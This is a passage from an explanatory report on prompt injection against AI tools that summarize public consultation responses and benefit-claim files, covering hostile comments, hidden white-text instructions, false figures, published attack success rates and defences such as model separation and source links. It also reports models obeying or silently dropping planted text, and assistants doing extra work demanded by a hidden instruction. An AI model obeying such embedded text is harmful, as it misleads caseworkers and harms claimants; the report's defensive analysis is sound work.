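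Grouping responses by label complicates the attack, because the attacker's response goes into a batch with others that seem to take the same side. To suppress his opponents' arguments, he would have to pose as an opponent. He could also send more responses. Forty responses assigned at random would reach about 25 of the 40 batches, so this attack would combine naturally with a flood of fake comments.

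In the merging step, the model receives only the themes and their descriptions, not the original responses. The 40 batches have produced 480 themes, and the code repeats the merging until no more than 30 remain or the list stops shrinking. An instruction could affect this step only if a theme's description still contained it. An invented theme can affect the step more easily because it needs no instruction and looks like any other entry.

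Once a theme is on the final list, the model compares all 2,000 responses with it. A wholly invented theme would match few responses and end up near the bottom of the dashboard. A distorted version of a real theme could do more damage. For example, if the list combined "wants a later start date" with "opposes the rule", the model would count every response asking for a delay under a heading that suggests opposition.

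In the worst case, a theme's description would still contain an instruction, and one response could affect the matches for everyone, because the software puts the full list of themes into all 100 matching prompts. This seems unlikely, because the model would have to copy the instruction into a theme and keep it through merging and rewording, and an official would then have to approve a theme that would probably look absurd. A missing theme is much easier to overlook, because the policy team would notice the gap only if they knew the responses well.

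The hostile response appears in full again, alongside 19 others, when the model matches responses to themes. It could also affect the matches for those others, which would bring the share affected to 1% of the total. The software checks that the model returns an answer for every response, which catches a missing response but not a wrong theme.

Consult's best protection is that no single prompt produces the result. An official who pastes a hundred comments into a chatbot and asks for a summary lacks this protection, because a hostile comment is in the same prompt that produces the whole summary. Erickson, who interviewed 26 people at American state and federal agencies, reports that one way staff are exploring AI is by pasting in comments and asking for a summary or themes.

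### Replacing one opinion in a small group

The closest experiment used much smaller groups. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025, last revised February 2026) used opinions from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people discussed public policy. A language model read a group's opinions and wrote a statement of its consensus. The researchers then replaced one opinion with an attack text and had the model write the statement again.

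They tested 62 policy questions, all beginning with "Should", on three small models: LLaMA 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B. A separate classifier judged whether each opinion and each consensus statement agreed with the policy, disagreed or was unclear. The researchers scored each opinion *v* as 1, −1 or 0 accordingly, and took the average as the group's net position:

*net position = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n*

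A group with three people in favour and two against has a net position of 0.2. An evenly split group has a net position of 0.

For groups with the same net position, the agreement rate is the share of cases in which the consensus stayed the same after the attack:

*agreement rate = cases with an unchanged consensus / all cases*

The researchers included only cases where the model had correctly identified the group's position before the attack, so without an attack the rate is 100% by definition.

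The agreement rate fell most sharply in evenly balanced groups. This makes sense, because when a group is five to nothing in favour, the model has plenty of evidence against a lone dissenting text, while in a split group a small influence can decide the answer. That is a problem for agencies, since a distorted summary is also most likely to affect the decision when a consultation is closely divided.

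*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis with a newer version of the study, measures this in seven small models. Attacks in favour of the policy moved 79.2% of the unclear consensus statements to agreement, compared with 58% of those originally in disagreement. Attacks against the policy moved 49.2% of the unclear statements to disagreement, compared with 35.3% of those originally in agreement.

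The design probably exaggerates how vulnerable balanced groups are, because the attack text replaces a real opinion, which changes the balance. Suppose two people support a policy and two oppose it, and the attack replaces one supporter's opinion. The remaining opinions are two to one against. A model that ignored the attack and summarized those three correctly would still count as having changed its answer. If the researchers chose which opinion to replace regardless of its content, this effect would push no more than about half of the balanced groups towards agreement, so it can't explain the 79.2%, though it could explain much of the 49.2%.

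Gudiño and colleagues also compared five styles of attack. Direct orders and claims that the group could never agree changed the consensus more often than emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements or invented statistics. The differences are uncertain because results varied widely within each style. The researchers call the two successful styles "rational-sounding arguments", but that label doesn't fit an order to ignore the other participants. In the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero gives a better explanation, which is that the models have trouble distinguishing what participants wrote from the system's instructions.

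In the benefit-claim test, by contrast, the attacks that survived the defences replaced an official entry with false figures. A group discussion has no official entry to replace, and an invented poll is just one participant's argument.

Attacks also worked better when they pushed the consensus towards the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, than when they favoured left-wing parties that support independence for parts of the UK. Nobody knows why, but an agency that has to treat both sides equally would need to check whether its own model shows the same difference.

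These groups are a poor guide to the size of the effect in Consult. One text in five is a much larger share of the input than one in 50, and the model could write any statement. The models were also small, and the strongest current ones are much harder to control with an inserted instruction. But such an instruction doesn't necessarily become less effective as the number of other responses grows, so it would be unsafe to assume that the effect in Consult is a tenth as large.

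### Why removing the attack didn't fix the summary

Gudiño and colleagues also built a defence with three parts. A detector first looks for attack texts and replaces each one with "Opinion Deleted". The software then reduces each remaining opinion to a label, for or against, and a few bullet points giving the reasons. Finally, the researchers trained the summarizing model to work out the balance of opinion before writing its statement, by rewarding it when the statement matched that balance.

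The detector caught 99.31% of the attack texts and flagged none of the genuine opinions. However, all the attacks came from 40 templates, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study a published detector before trying to evade it.

Catching the attacks did surprisingly little for the summaries. In the thesis, attacks changed the consensus of an undefended LLaMA model in 57.9% of cases:

| Defence | Cases where the consensus changed |
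|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| All three parts | 20.2% |

The detector had removed nearly every attack, so the model made most of those remaining errors when no attack was present. The missing participant doesn't explain them, because Gudiño-Rosero recalculated the majority without that person. He notes that models without the extra training are bad at calculating a majority. Giving an AI agent a calculator instead of training the model lowered the rate to 29.6%, which supports this explanation. In Consult, the model only labels responses and ordinary software counts them, so this weakness should matter less.

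Even the full defence had trouble with balanced groups. In the February paper, it reliably kept a group that leaned one way from flipping to the other side, but it turned some balanced groups into clear supporters or opponents, even without an attack. In the thesis, more than 75% of the unclear statements stayed unclear, but under attacks against a policy, 21.1% of them moved to agreement, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The defence also changed the consensus in about 15% of cases without an attack. An agency with few attackers could therefore do more harm than good by installing it, much as marking harmed honest files in the benefit-claim test.

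### Errors without an attacker

A model can misrepresent a consultation even when no one tries to manipulate the result. As the first section mentioned, Consult had 62% agreement with a senior adviser on themes, but DSIT points out that this figure understates its performance, because a response can have several themes and the test gave no credit for getting only some of them right.

On the simpler question of whether a response supported the proposal, Consult agreed with the senior adviser about 85% of the time, similar to the human coders. At that rate, Consult and the adviser would disagree on about 300 of 2,000 responses, while a hostile response could change only one label at that step. Ordinary errors may partly cancel out because they go in both directions. An attacker's changes all go in one direction, but it would take many of them to stand out from the ordinary errors.

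A much larger evaluation used the Department for Work and Pensions' 2025 consultation on disability benefits. In the main test, 125 reviewers checked 70,738 responses, with one reviewer per response, and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of them. Consult's F1 score was 0.816. In an earlier round, two reviewers checked the same 17,000 responses and scored only 0.710 for agreement with each other. Incubator for AI concludes that Consult matches responses to themes at least as well as a human process.

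That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The reviewers saw Consult's answers already ticked and decided whether to change them, taking a median of 19 seconds per response. A reviewer who accepted every answer without reading would have given Consult a perfect score. These are typical conditions for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Policy experts also gave further feedback on the themes between the two rounds, so the scores may not refer to the same list of themes.

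Results for a batch of responses from a campaign website support the same conclusion. When two reviewers checked each response, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored about 0.86. A tool is unlikely to improve that much between rounds, so the score must depend heavily on the reviewers or the list of themes.

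Reviewers in the main test added 19,047 matches and removed 6,498, which suggests that Consult misses themes more often than it invents them. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) found the F1 score of 0.76 mentioned earlier for the Scottish consultation, where reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged. Their changes were concentrated on a few themes, so an agency that checks a sample early could find and fix the worst ones.

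### What happens to unusual comments

These scores measure how well the model matches responses to a list of themes, but they reveal little about whether the list is right. In the disability consultation, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "none of the above", meaning they gave a real answer that no theme covered. Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as reassurance that the list had no common theme missing. But 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, and any of them could have contained an argument that nobody else made.

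The evaluation also left themes raised in fewer than 5% of responses out of its check on rankings, because small changes in their numbers can change their rank a lot. In a consultation with 2,000 responses, that would exclude a theme that 99 people raised. ThemeFinder has an optional function for grouping themes that by default returns only those above a 10% threshold. Such cut-offs make sense for measuring opinion, but an agency also needs to find the one response that points out a mistake in the rule. The newer step that picks out detailed evidence could help, because it selects responses for their content, however few people agree with them.

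A single comment can matter a great deal. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules and used AI to compare them with the text of the final rules. When they matched a comment to a provision the agency had added, the agency had adopted the comment's wording 26% of the time. At least seven federal agencies now report using AI to help analyse comments.

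Whether a model gives an unusual argument its own theme depends partly on which model the agency buys. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. All four were 93–96% accurate on whether a comment supported the rule, but that measure doesn't show how differently they grouped the arguments. Mistral Medium sorted the comments into an average of 137 themes and GPT-5.4 into 237. Some of the extra themes may be duplicates, but an official using Mistral would probably see some distinct arguments merged into broader ones.

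When the researchers gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories, the models' deeper disagreements disappeared. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid the disagreements without resolving them. The same could be true of Consult, where everyone works from one approved list. In a smaller test with 40 comments, a human annotator could revise their own labels after seeing the models' labels. The revisions often introduced a reading that none of the models had produced, so combining several models' answers won't necessarily recover what one of them missed.

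The most direct evidence on minority views comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which tested 18 models on summaries of public opinion. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two of its questions and asked people whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. A model trained on human ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

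Every model gave lower scores to people who thought they were in the minority. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. For opinions that software identified as unusual in substance, such as one connecting tariffs with conversations about race, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

The gap of 0.08 is slightly larger than the difference in overall scores between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was 0.07. The measurement is somewhat uncertain because the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with human ones, at about 0.48. The scoring model may also be worse at recognizing an unusual opinion in a summary, and the random groups can't rule that out. People who called themselves a minority often wrote vaguely or said they weren't sure, which would make their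 views hard for anyone to summarize.

Some evidence points the other way. In the British experiment that supplied Gudiño's data, participants preferred AI-written statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as better at reflecting minority views. Those groups had about five members, so the model had few opinions to leave out. In the 18-model test, the quality of summaries improved up to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. Consult's batches of 50 are within that range, but the tool still has to merge hundreds of themes into 30 or fewer, and a rare argument could easily be lost in that step.

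One possible remedy is to control which comments the model reads. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) proposes sorting opinions into groups, then having the model summarize a selection from each. This keeps the largest group from crowding out the others, but most comments never reach the summarizing model, and a lone attacker can gain more influence. If his comment is unusual enough to get a group almost to itself, the software will probably select it and put it in a much smaller prompt, alongside fewer genuine opinions.

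## Building the system so that a submission cannot give it orders

Detecting hostile text solved only part of the problem in both the benefit-claim test and the consensus experiment. An agency can also limit what a submission can change after the assistant reads it. Ordinary software around the model enforces most of these limits, so they still work when the model follows an instruction it should have ignored.

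### How far the model can protect itself

Developers now train their models to ignore instructions in the material they process, and the best models usually do. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injections, which an attacker types into the chat, and 97.13% for resisting indirect ones, which include instructions placed in a submission. Nearly 3 in 100 indirect attacks still worked in that test. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

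Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 tests of web browsing, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. With only 129 tests, the attacks' true success rate could still be about 2%. On the 15-attempt Gray Swan test, the attack success rate was 2.0% against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so these figures can't be used to compare the safety of their models.

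Whether an attack succeeds also depends on what the model is doing and how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had got through 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An assistant that only reads claims is closer to the restricted setting, and a claimant usually gets one try.

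The CVs contained about 70 embedded instructions per 100,000 files. At that rate, a model that resists 97% of them would follow about two in that many files, far fewer than the ordinary errors such a system makes. But the new figures do not cover GPT-4o, the older model behind Consult and the Home Office's asylum tool. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) notes that published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though its tasks are long office jobs that give attackers more openings than summarizing does.

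### At intake: comparing the file with the page

When an electronic file arrives, the agency's software can extract the stored text and also run character recognition on an image of each page. It then compares the two results and reports words that appear in only one of them. White text normally appears only in the extracted version. If a file displays one income and stores another, the software reports both figures.

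The closest evidence on cost comes from the CV study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues. Its more expensive detector used an AI model to make this kind of comparison and cost only about 1.4 cents per CV, or roughly $1,400 for 100,000 files.

False alarms are likely to be a bigger burden, because someone has to look at each one. Some will occur because character recognition misreads smudges and handwriting. Many scanned PDFs also contain an invisible layer of text that the scanner added to make the document searchable, so a check that reported all invisible text would flag thousands of them. Comparing the two readings avoids most of these false alarms, because the invisible layer largely repeats what is on the page. The software could ignore small differences in spelling and report only added or missing sentences and any difference in an amount, date or account number.

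The comparison can't catch anything plainly visible, such as an instruction in black type or a false income in an employer's letter. It also protects the summary only if the model then receives the text from the picture, or if someone resolves the differences first. An agency that relies on pictures should check that its supplier's software uses them, because one product in Liu and Ming's test apparently didn't always do so.

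### While reading: one document, no tools, no secrets

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. A model that writes summaries doesn't need to send email, change records or open other people's files, so the agency can withhold those tools. DWP runs its post-sorting tools with no connection to the internet.

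The agency can also give the model each submission in a separate prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to CV screening, where one CV might contain an instruction to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. If the model scores each CV separately and ordinary software ranks the scores, the instruction can't change other candidates' scores. Applicants can still raise their own scores, which the researchers consider tolerable because a very good CV would do the same. This is less reassuring for benefit claims, because a false statement there would change the applicant's own result.

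In Consult, isolation would mean matching each response to themes separately instead of in batches of 20. On DSIT's figures, the tool would still cost a twentieth as much as using people even if its cost rose twentyfold. Drawing up the themes is harder to isolate because the model has to process many responses together to find what they have in common.

The same approach works within a single case file. If the model reads the employer's letter separately from the application form, an instruction in the letter can't change what the model reports from the form. But the model also can't use the letter to explain why the form gives a higher income, so a later step has to combine the facts.

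Secrets are the easiest thing to protect, because a model that never receives them can't reveal them. Cisneros-González and colleagues put the office's internal rules in the prompt, and some attacks extracted them. Without the rules, the model can't check eligibility, but ordinary software can do much of that, as the researchers' scoring program did. Such a program is better suited to checking age and income limits than to judging whether a family's need is urgent.

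### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Some assistants have to do more than write summaries, and might ask an applicant for a missing payslip or send the file to another office. In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing such work between two models. A privileged model takes instructions from officials and can use tools, but never receives the submission. A quarantined model reads the submission and has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model can pass on without reading.

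*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops this idea further. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain, the privileged model in this design writes a short program before anything reads the untrusted text. For a benefit claim, the program might read the income from the payslip, compare it with the figure on the form, and request another payslip if the two differ. The submission supplies the values but can't add a step, such as changing the bank account.

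This works as long as the privileged model can plan without the submission's contents. When it can't, which is often, Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model send it a few kinds of data: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list that the designers wrote in advance. These can't hold a sentence, so they can't carry an instruction. They also limit the length of lists, since a long enough series of numbers could spell out a message in code.

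They built three assistants, each with and without this separation. In the shopping test, a product review contained the attack. In the scheduling test, the other person's email contained a request for private calendar entries, and in the programming test, a bug report contained a request for an unrelated file. The shopping and scheduling assistants used GPT-4o, and the programming assistant used GPT-5.2.

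| Task | Completed, one model | Completed, separated | Attacks that worked, one model | Attacks that worked, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing a software bug | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Separation stopped every attack and caused no measurable loss of performance in shopping and scheduling. The system performed worse at fixing bugs because a bug report explains the problem in ordinary language, and most of that explanation can't be conveyed by a number or a label. The same is true of many letters to a benefits office. The results without separation are also a warning to agencies that still use GPT-4o.

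Gudiño and colleagues borrowed the idea for their structured opinions but relaxed it by allowing free text as bullet points. They acknowledge that an attack could survive the conversion, and that the model might lose nuance or add reasons the participant never gave.

### Why a safe system can still produce a false summary

All of these designs protect actions much better than the accuracy of a summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to email someone's schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar can't make the assistant write to anyone else, but it can change what the email says. A summary for a caseworker consists entirely of content like the text of that email, which these designs don't protect.

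Restricting data types doesn't help either, because €1,390 is a valid number whether or not it is true. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from their definition of an attack and list it as a limitation of their method. Their shopping assistant has some protection against a false review because it takes the median of all the reviewers' scores. A benefit claim usually contains only one letter from one employer, so taking a median would not protect against a false one.

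A caseworker who reads a summary takes the place of the privileged model. She has the power to act, and she reads the quarantined model's free text. She needs that text to decide, so the agency can't restrict her to numbers and labels. It has to help her see where each statement came from.

### At output: fixed fields, source links and cross-checks

For routine facts, the agency can still limit the system's output to fixed fields and labels. If the system can return only a number for income and a choice from a list, an instruction in a submitted letter can't make it write that the application meets all requirements. DSIT already checks that Consult's output has a set structure, which catches malformed answers but not a wrong theme in the correct format.

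Fixed fields also leave out anything the designers didn't expect, such as the reason a claimant's income fell. A short free-text note can preserve this, as long as only the caseworker reads it and no other software acts on it.

Every sentence in that note should link to the document and passage it came from, so the caseworker can see, for example, that an income figure comes from an attachment and not the form. Ordinary software can catch invented quotations by checking that the quoted words occur in the linked passage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that checking links takes the reader's time and that models don't always attribute statements reliably.

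Links also can't reveal an omission. The same researchers describe a strict design for a medicines chatbot, in which it shows only passages from the official leaflet. A user could still manipulate it into leaving out a warning. The inheritance on page 31 of a long submission could be left out of the summary in the same way.

A genuine source does not guarantee a sound conclusion either. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) had a small model answer 600 questions about organizations' policies, such as whether a rule allowed some use of data. In the version with the fullest checks on its records, every citation pointed to a passage the system had retrieved, but only 53.8% of its decisions were correct.

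Cross-checks address false figures more directly. Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest that software compare every number in the summary with the authoritative fields and reject any that conflict. They also suggest ranking sources so that the model can't use a figure from an attachment when the official record has one. They tested neither idea. Taken literally, both would hide a cut in hours that a tenant reported honestly, so the software should keep both figures and report the conflict.

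The agency can go further with facts that are already in official fields. Software can copy the declared income from the form to the top of the summary, so that the model never writes it and no attachment can replace it. This takes almost no work. It doesn't help with facts the form doesn't cover, or with a false income that the applicant entered on the form.

Fixed rules work less well when they replace the model's judgement. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues let a set of rules override the model's decisions, and the rules changed 401 of the 600. Of these, 181 went from wrong to right and 137 from right to wrong. All of the net gain came from questions about conflicting policies, where the correct answer was always to send the case to a person. On the other questions, the rules reduced the number of correct answers by about 45. The researchers recommend using rules to check explicit requirements,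 such as whether a mandatory document is missing, but not to answer questions that need interpretation.

### The housing-aid file again

The tenant declared an income of €1,720, her employer's letter gives €1,390, and the limit is €1,500. The table shows what would happen under each measure in three cases: a hidden instruction to leave out the income, a lower figure that is false, and a lower figure that is true because her hours fell.

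| Measure | Hidden instruction | False figure in the letter | Real cut in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing text with the page image | Finds the white text | No effect | No effect |
| Reading the letter separately | Limits the damage to the letter's contents | No effect | May miss the link to the form |
| Fixed fields | Block "meets all requirements", but the letter's income may go missing | Accept €1,390 | Accept €1,390, may lose the reason |
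| Source links | Can't show the omission | Show that €1,390 comes from the letter | Show that €1,390 comes from the letter |
| Copying and comparing official fields | Keeps €1,720 in the summary | Reports the conflict | Reports the conflict |

No single measure handles all three cases, but intake comparison and official fields together address most of the risk. Even if the model follows the hidden instruction, the caseworker still sees an income over the limit. Guardrails, which worked well against direct orders in the benefit-claim test, could remove the instruction before the model reads it.

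The last two columns are almost identical because the software can't distinguish a false letter from an honest one. The caseworker still has to find out which figure is right, as she would without the assistant.

### Around the system: test documents, logs and full readings

An agency can find out how well these measures work together by submitting its own test documents. Staff write artificial claims with known answers, add embedded instructions or false figures to some, and send them all through the whole process, from file conversion to the caseworker's screen. They should repeat the test whenever the agency changes the model or the PDF converter, and they have to keep inventing new attacks. Staff also need to mark the test claims in a separate system so that nobody pays them.

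Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If none of 100 planted documents changes the output, the true success rate for that kind of attack could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 documents with no successes. DWP reports that its post-sorting tools passed their original test without failure. For a theme with only 15 synthetic documents, the error rate could still be as high as 18%, so the manual review that followed is much more important than the test.

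Logs let the agency work out later what went wrong. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues record the evidence used, the model and policy versions, the time, and a hash of the material (a short code that changes if anyone alters the material). For a benefit claim, the agency would also need the original file, the extracted text, the summary and any corrections by the caseworker. Without the extracted text, nobody can easily tell whether the converter or the model made the mistake.

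Keeping all this means storing more sensitive information about people who often have little choice but to supply it. DWP deletes the data its tools use to classify a letter and passes on only the result, with a reference to the scanned original. This protects privacy, but an investigator would have to rerun the scan through the same software versions to see what the model read. Keeping a hash of the extracted text would at least show whether the second run extracted the same text, without storing another copy of the letter.

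The agency should also have people read a random sample of cases in full, including ones where no check found a problem. These readers should form their own view before they see the summary, because Consult's reviewers started from its answers and mostly left them unchanged. At the 9% error rate of the Home Office's pilot, a sample of 200 summaries would contain around 18 faulty ones. But if embedded instructions were as rare as they were in the CVs, the same sample would have only a 13% chance of including one, so the agency also needs planted documents to test the system against rare attacks.

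### What official records and guidance ask for

The public records for the two British tools don't mention manipulation by the people who write in. DSIT's section on Consult's risks covers bias in the model, the difficulty of explaining its output, specialist language, and legal concerns about whether officials properly consider every response. DSIT's tests found that the themes remained reliable despite errors in grammar and spelling, but this doesn't show whether the tool can resist deliberate manipulation. In its record, DWP states that it identified no key risk at any stage and that a security review found no vulnerabilities.

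The omission is partly understandable for DWP, since its classifier reads scanned paper and can't follow instructions, but DWP's risk section also doesn't cover letters worded to get onto the vulnerability list. The omission is harder to justify for Consult, which feeds a general-purpose model free text that anyone can submit. Either department may have run tests that it didn't publish, and DSIT's record dates from when Consult had only a few test users.

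Other official guidance relies heavily on human review. According to Cisneros-González and colleagues, Spain's data protection agency requires competent staff to check AI-generated content, and a person to validate any use that affects someone's rights before it takes effect. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The researchers point out that having a person approve each decision doesn't neutralize an attack on the summary that person relies on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired or overloaded people may approve things they shouldn't.

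NIST's Generative AI Profile treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. An agency can estimate the seriousness from what its assistant can change, but it can learn the likelihood only by testing. The British records already have a section for test results, where a department could publish how many hostile documents it planted and how many changed what a caseworker saw.

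## What the assistant should tell the caseworker

When an agency plants a test document, its staff know what to look for on the screen, but a caseworker handling real submissions knows only what the assistant reports. Source links and cross-checks can show her that two incomes conflict, but not that the employer's letter also contains a hidden instruction. She needs the assistant to flag when a submission contains something addressed to an AI. A bad flag can turn her against an honest applicant, and if flags appear too often, she will stop reading them.

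### How closely caseworkers check

Caseworkers could limit the damage from a steered summary by comparing every summary with the file, but research on automation bias suggests that some won't. Cisneros-González and colleagues cite reviews that found this bias in many fields where software supports decisions. The reviews linked it to heavy mental load and to output that is hard to verify. Both conditions apply when a caseworker has a long file to check at the end of a busy day.

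Experiments on public-sector decisions are more reassuring. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*, did not find that participants uniformly deferred to an algorithm's advice. They also tested whether participants followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype ("selective adherence"). But advice is probably easier to resist than a summary, because an official can check a recommendation against the facts in front of her, whereas she relies on a summary for the facts themselves.

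The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of AI summaries on real asylum cases in 2024, with 60 decision-makers using the tool in the first and 45 in the second. They reviewed interview transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. That works out at about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72, so they were probably still reading much of the original. Quality reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups.

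This is good news about accurate summaries, but the pilot couldn't show whether decision-makers would catch the errors in bad ones, because technical specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. In live use, according to Open Rights Group's figures, experts screen almost none of the summaries.

The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received. Only 26 people answered the survey after the first round, and the ministry left out the six replies from the second, so the 23% is probably six of those 26. With so few replies, the true share could be from about 11% to 42%. When a member of Parliament asked about error rates in April 2026, a week before the tool went live, Norris answered with the same figures from 2024.

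Doubting a summary helps only if the caseworker can check it against the source. The pilot's summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some users said this omission reduced the time they saved. None of the 11 people interviewed felt a summary had influenced their decision. They may be right, but people can't easily tell what has influenced them, and the Home Office itself warns about relying on self-reports.

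Caseworkers seem to check some of what they receive, and they could check more if they knew where to look. If the assistant flags the two or three facts that someone may have tried to change, caseworkers can spend the few minutes they have on those.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product, then those of the user. In a benefits office, the agency or its supplier is the developer and the caseworker is the user. File attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, so a model must treat any instruction in them as information about the document. A developer can give them some authority, for example by asking the model to follow a customer's stated preferences on style.

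OpenAI has since reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. The rule about attachments has therefore probably survived in substance.

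It is less clear whether a model should mention such an instruction. Under the 2025 version, a model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to its task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about those that may be intended but could do serious damage. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state prominently that it guessed.

In OpenAI's examples, the model reports embedded instructions in some cases but not in others. In one, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with an order to search her email for social security numbers and forward them. The model writes the summary she wanted, then mentions the order and asks whether she meant it. In another, a developer wants a one-word answer on whether a blog comment is spam, and the comment includes a sentence telling language models that it isn't spam. The right answer is just "YES", so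 the developer isn't told about the sentence.

An agency that asks for a label or a five-line summary can likewise expect the model not to mention such passages. If the agency wants them flagged, it has to instruct the model to report them and provide a separate field for this. It also has to test whether the model does so, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

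Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names three "principals" whose wishes Claude models should weigh in deciding how to help: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with the model, and the users. A claimant whose letter reaches Claude through the agency's software is none of these, so Claude should treat any instructions in her letter as information, not as orders. But she has the most to lose from a bad summary, and treating her letter as information doesn't mean that Claude can drop parts of it.

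### Ignoring, refusing or reporting

The simplest response to an embedded instruction is to ignore it and not mention it to the caseworker. If the model does this perfectly, the summary is correct, the caseworker loses no time and nobody suspects the applicant of anything.

However, models often ignore too much. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between models that obey a planted sentence, models that treat it as part of the text, and models that drop it. Standard security tests count the last two as successes. For example, a model translating product reviews can avoid obeying a planted command by leaving it out, and a reader who doesn't know the original won't notice the gap.

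To detect such gaps, the researchers planted sentences that the model needed for its task. In one test, the model had to list every university mentioned in a document, and the planted text asked which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeyed would answer "California". A model that read the question as part of the document would add Stanford to the list, and a model that dropped it would leave Stanford out. They ran 1,168 examples of this kind on 48 combinations of models and defences. None did well on both measures. These are some of the results:

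| Model and defence | Did not obey the planted text | Kept its content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign training | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with defensive tokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

Newer models may be better at both keeping planted text and not obeying it. The trade-off between the two isn't fixed. After further training that rewarded a model for treating planted text as content, it kept 83.2% of that text in editing tasks, up from 46.5%, and still obeyed it less than 1% of the time.

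A benefits office has good reason to worry about text missing from summaries, because ordinary letters often contain commands. Suppose a tenant quotes her landlord's message: "Tell the council to pay me directly or you're out." A model that leaves out anything resembling an instruction would omit this line, the most urgent in the letter because it is evidence that she may lose her home.

An assistant could instead refuse to process a file that contains an embedded instruction and pass it to the caseworker without a summary. The caseworker would then work from the original, which protects the decision fairly well. But the applicant would wait longer, perhaps because of text someone else wrote. A landlord could deliberately delay a tenant's claim by adding one sentence to the tenancy agreement. Refusal makes more sense for a single risky step, such as changing the bank account for a payment,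 than for the whole file.

As a general rule, the assistant should finish the summary and report the instruction to the caseworker. That way, the applicant keeps her place in the queue, and the caseworker can check the facts that the instruction concerned.

Reporting hidden text isn't enough if the text still affects the work. In the November 2026 quiz experiment, both assistants reported the hidden sixth problem but still solved it. Claude explained that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex noted that "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions". It treated the obvious commands that way but still did the extra work. Howard had asked for a "complete" answer sheet, which partly excuses the assistants.

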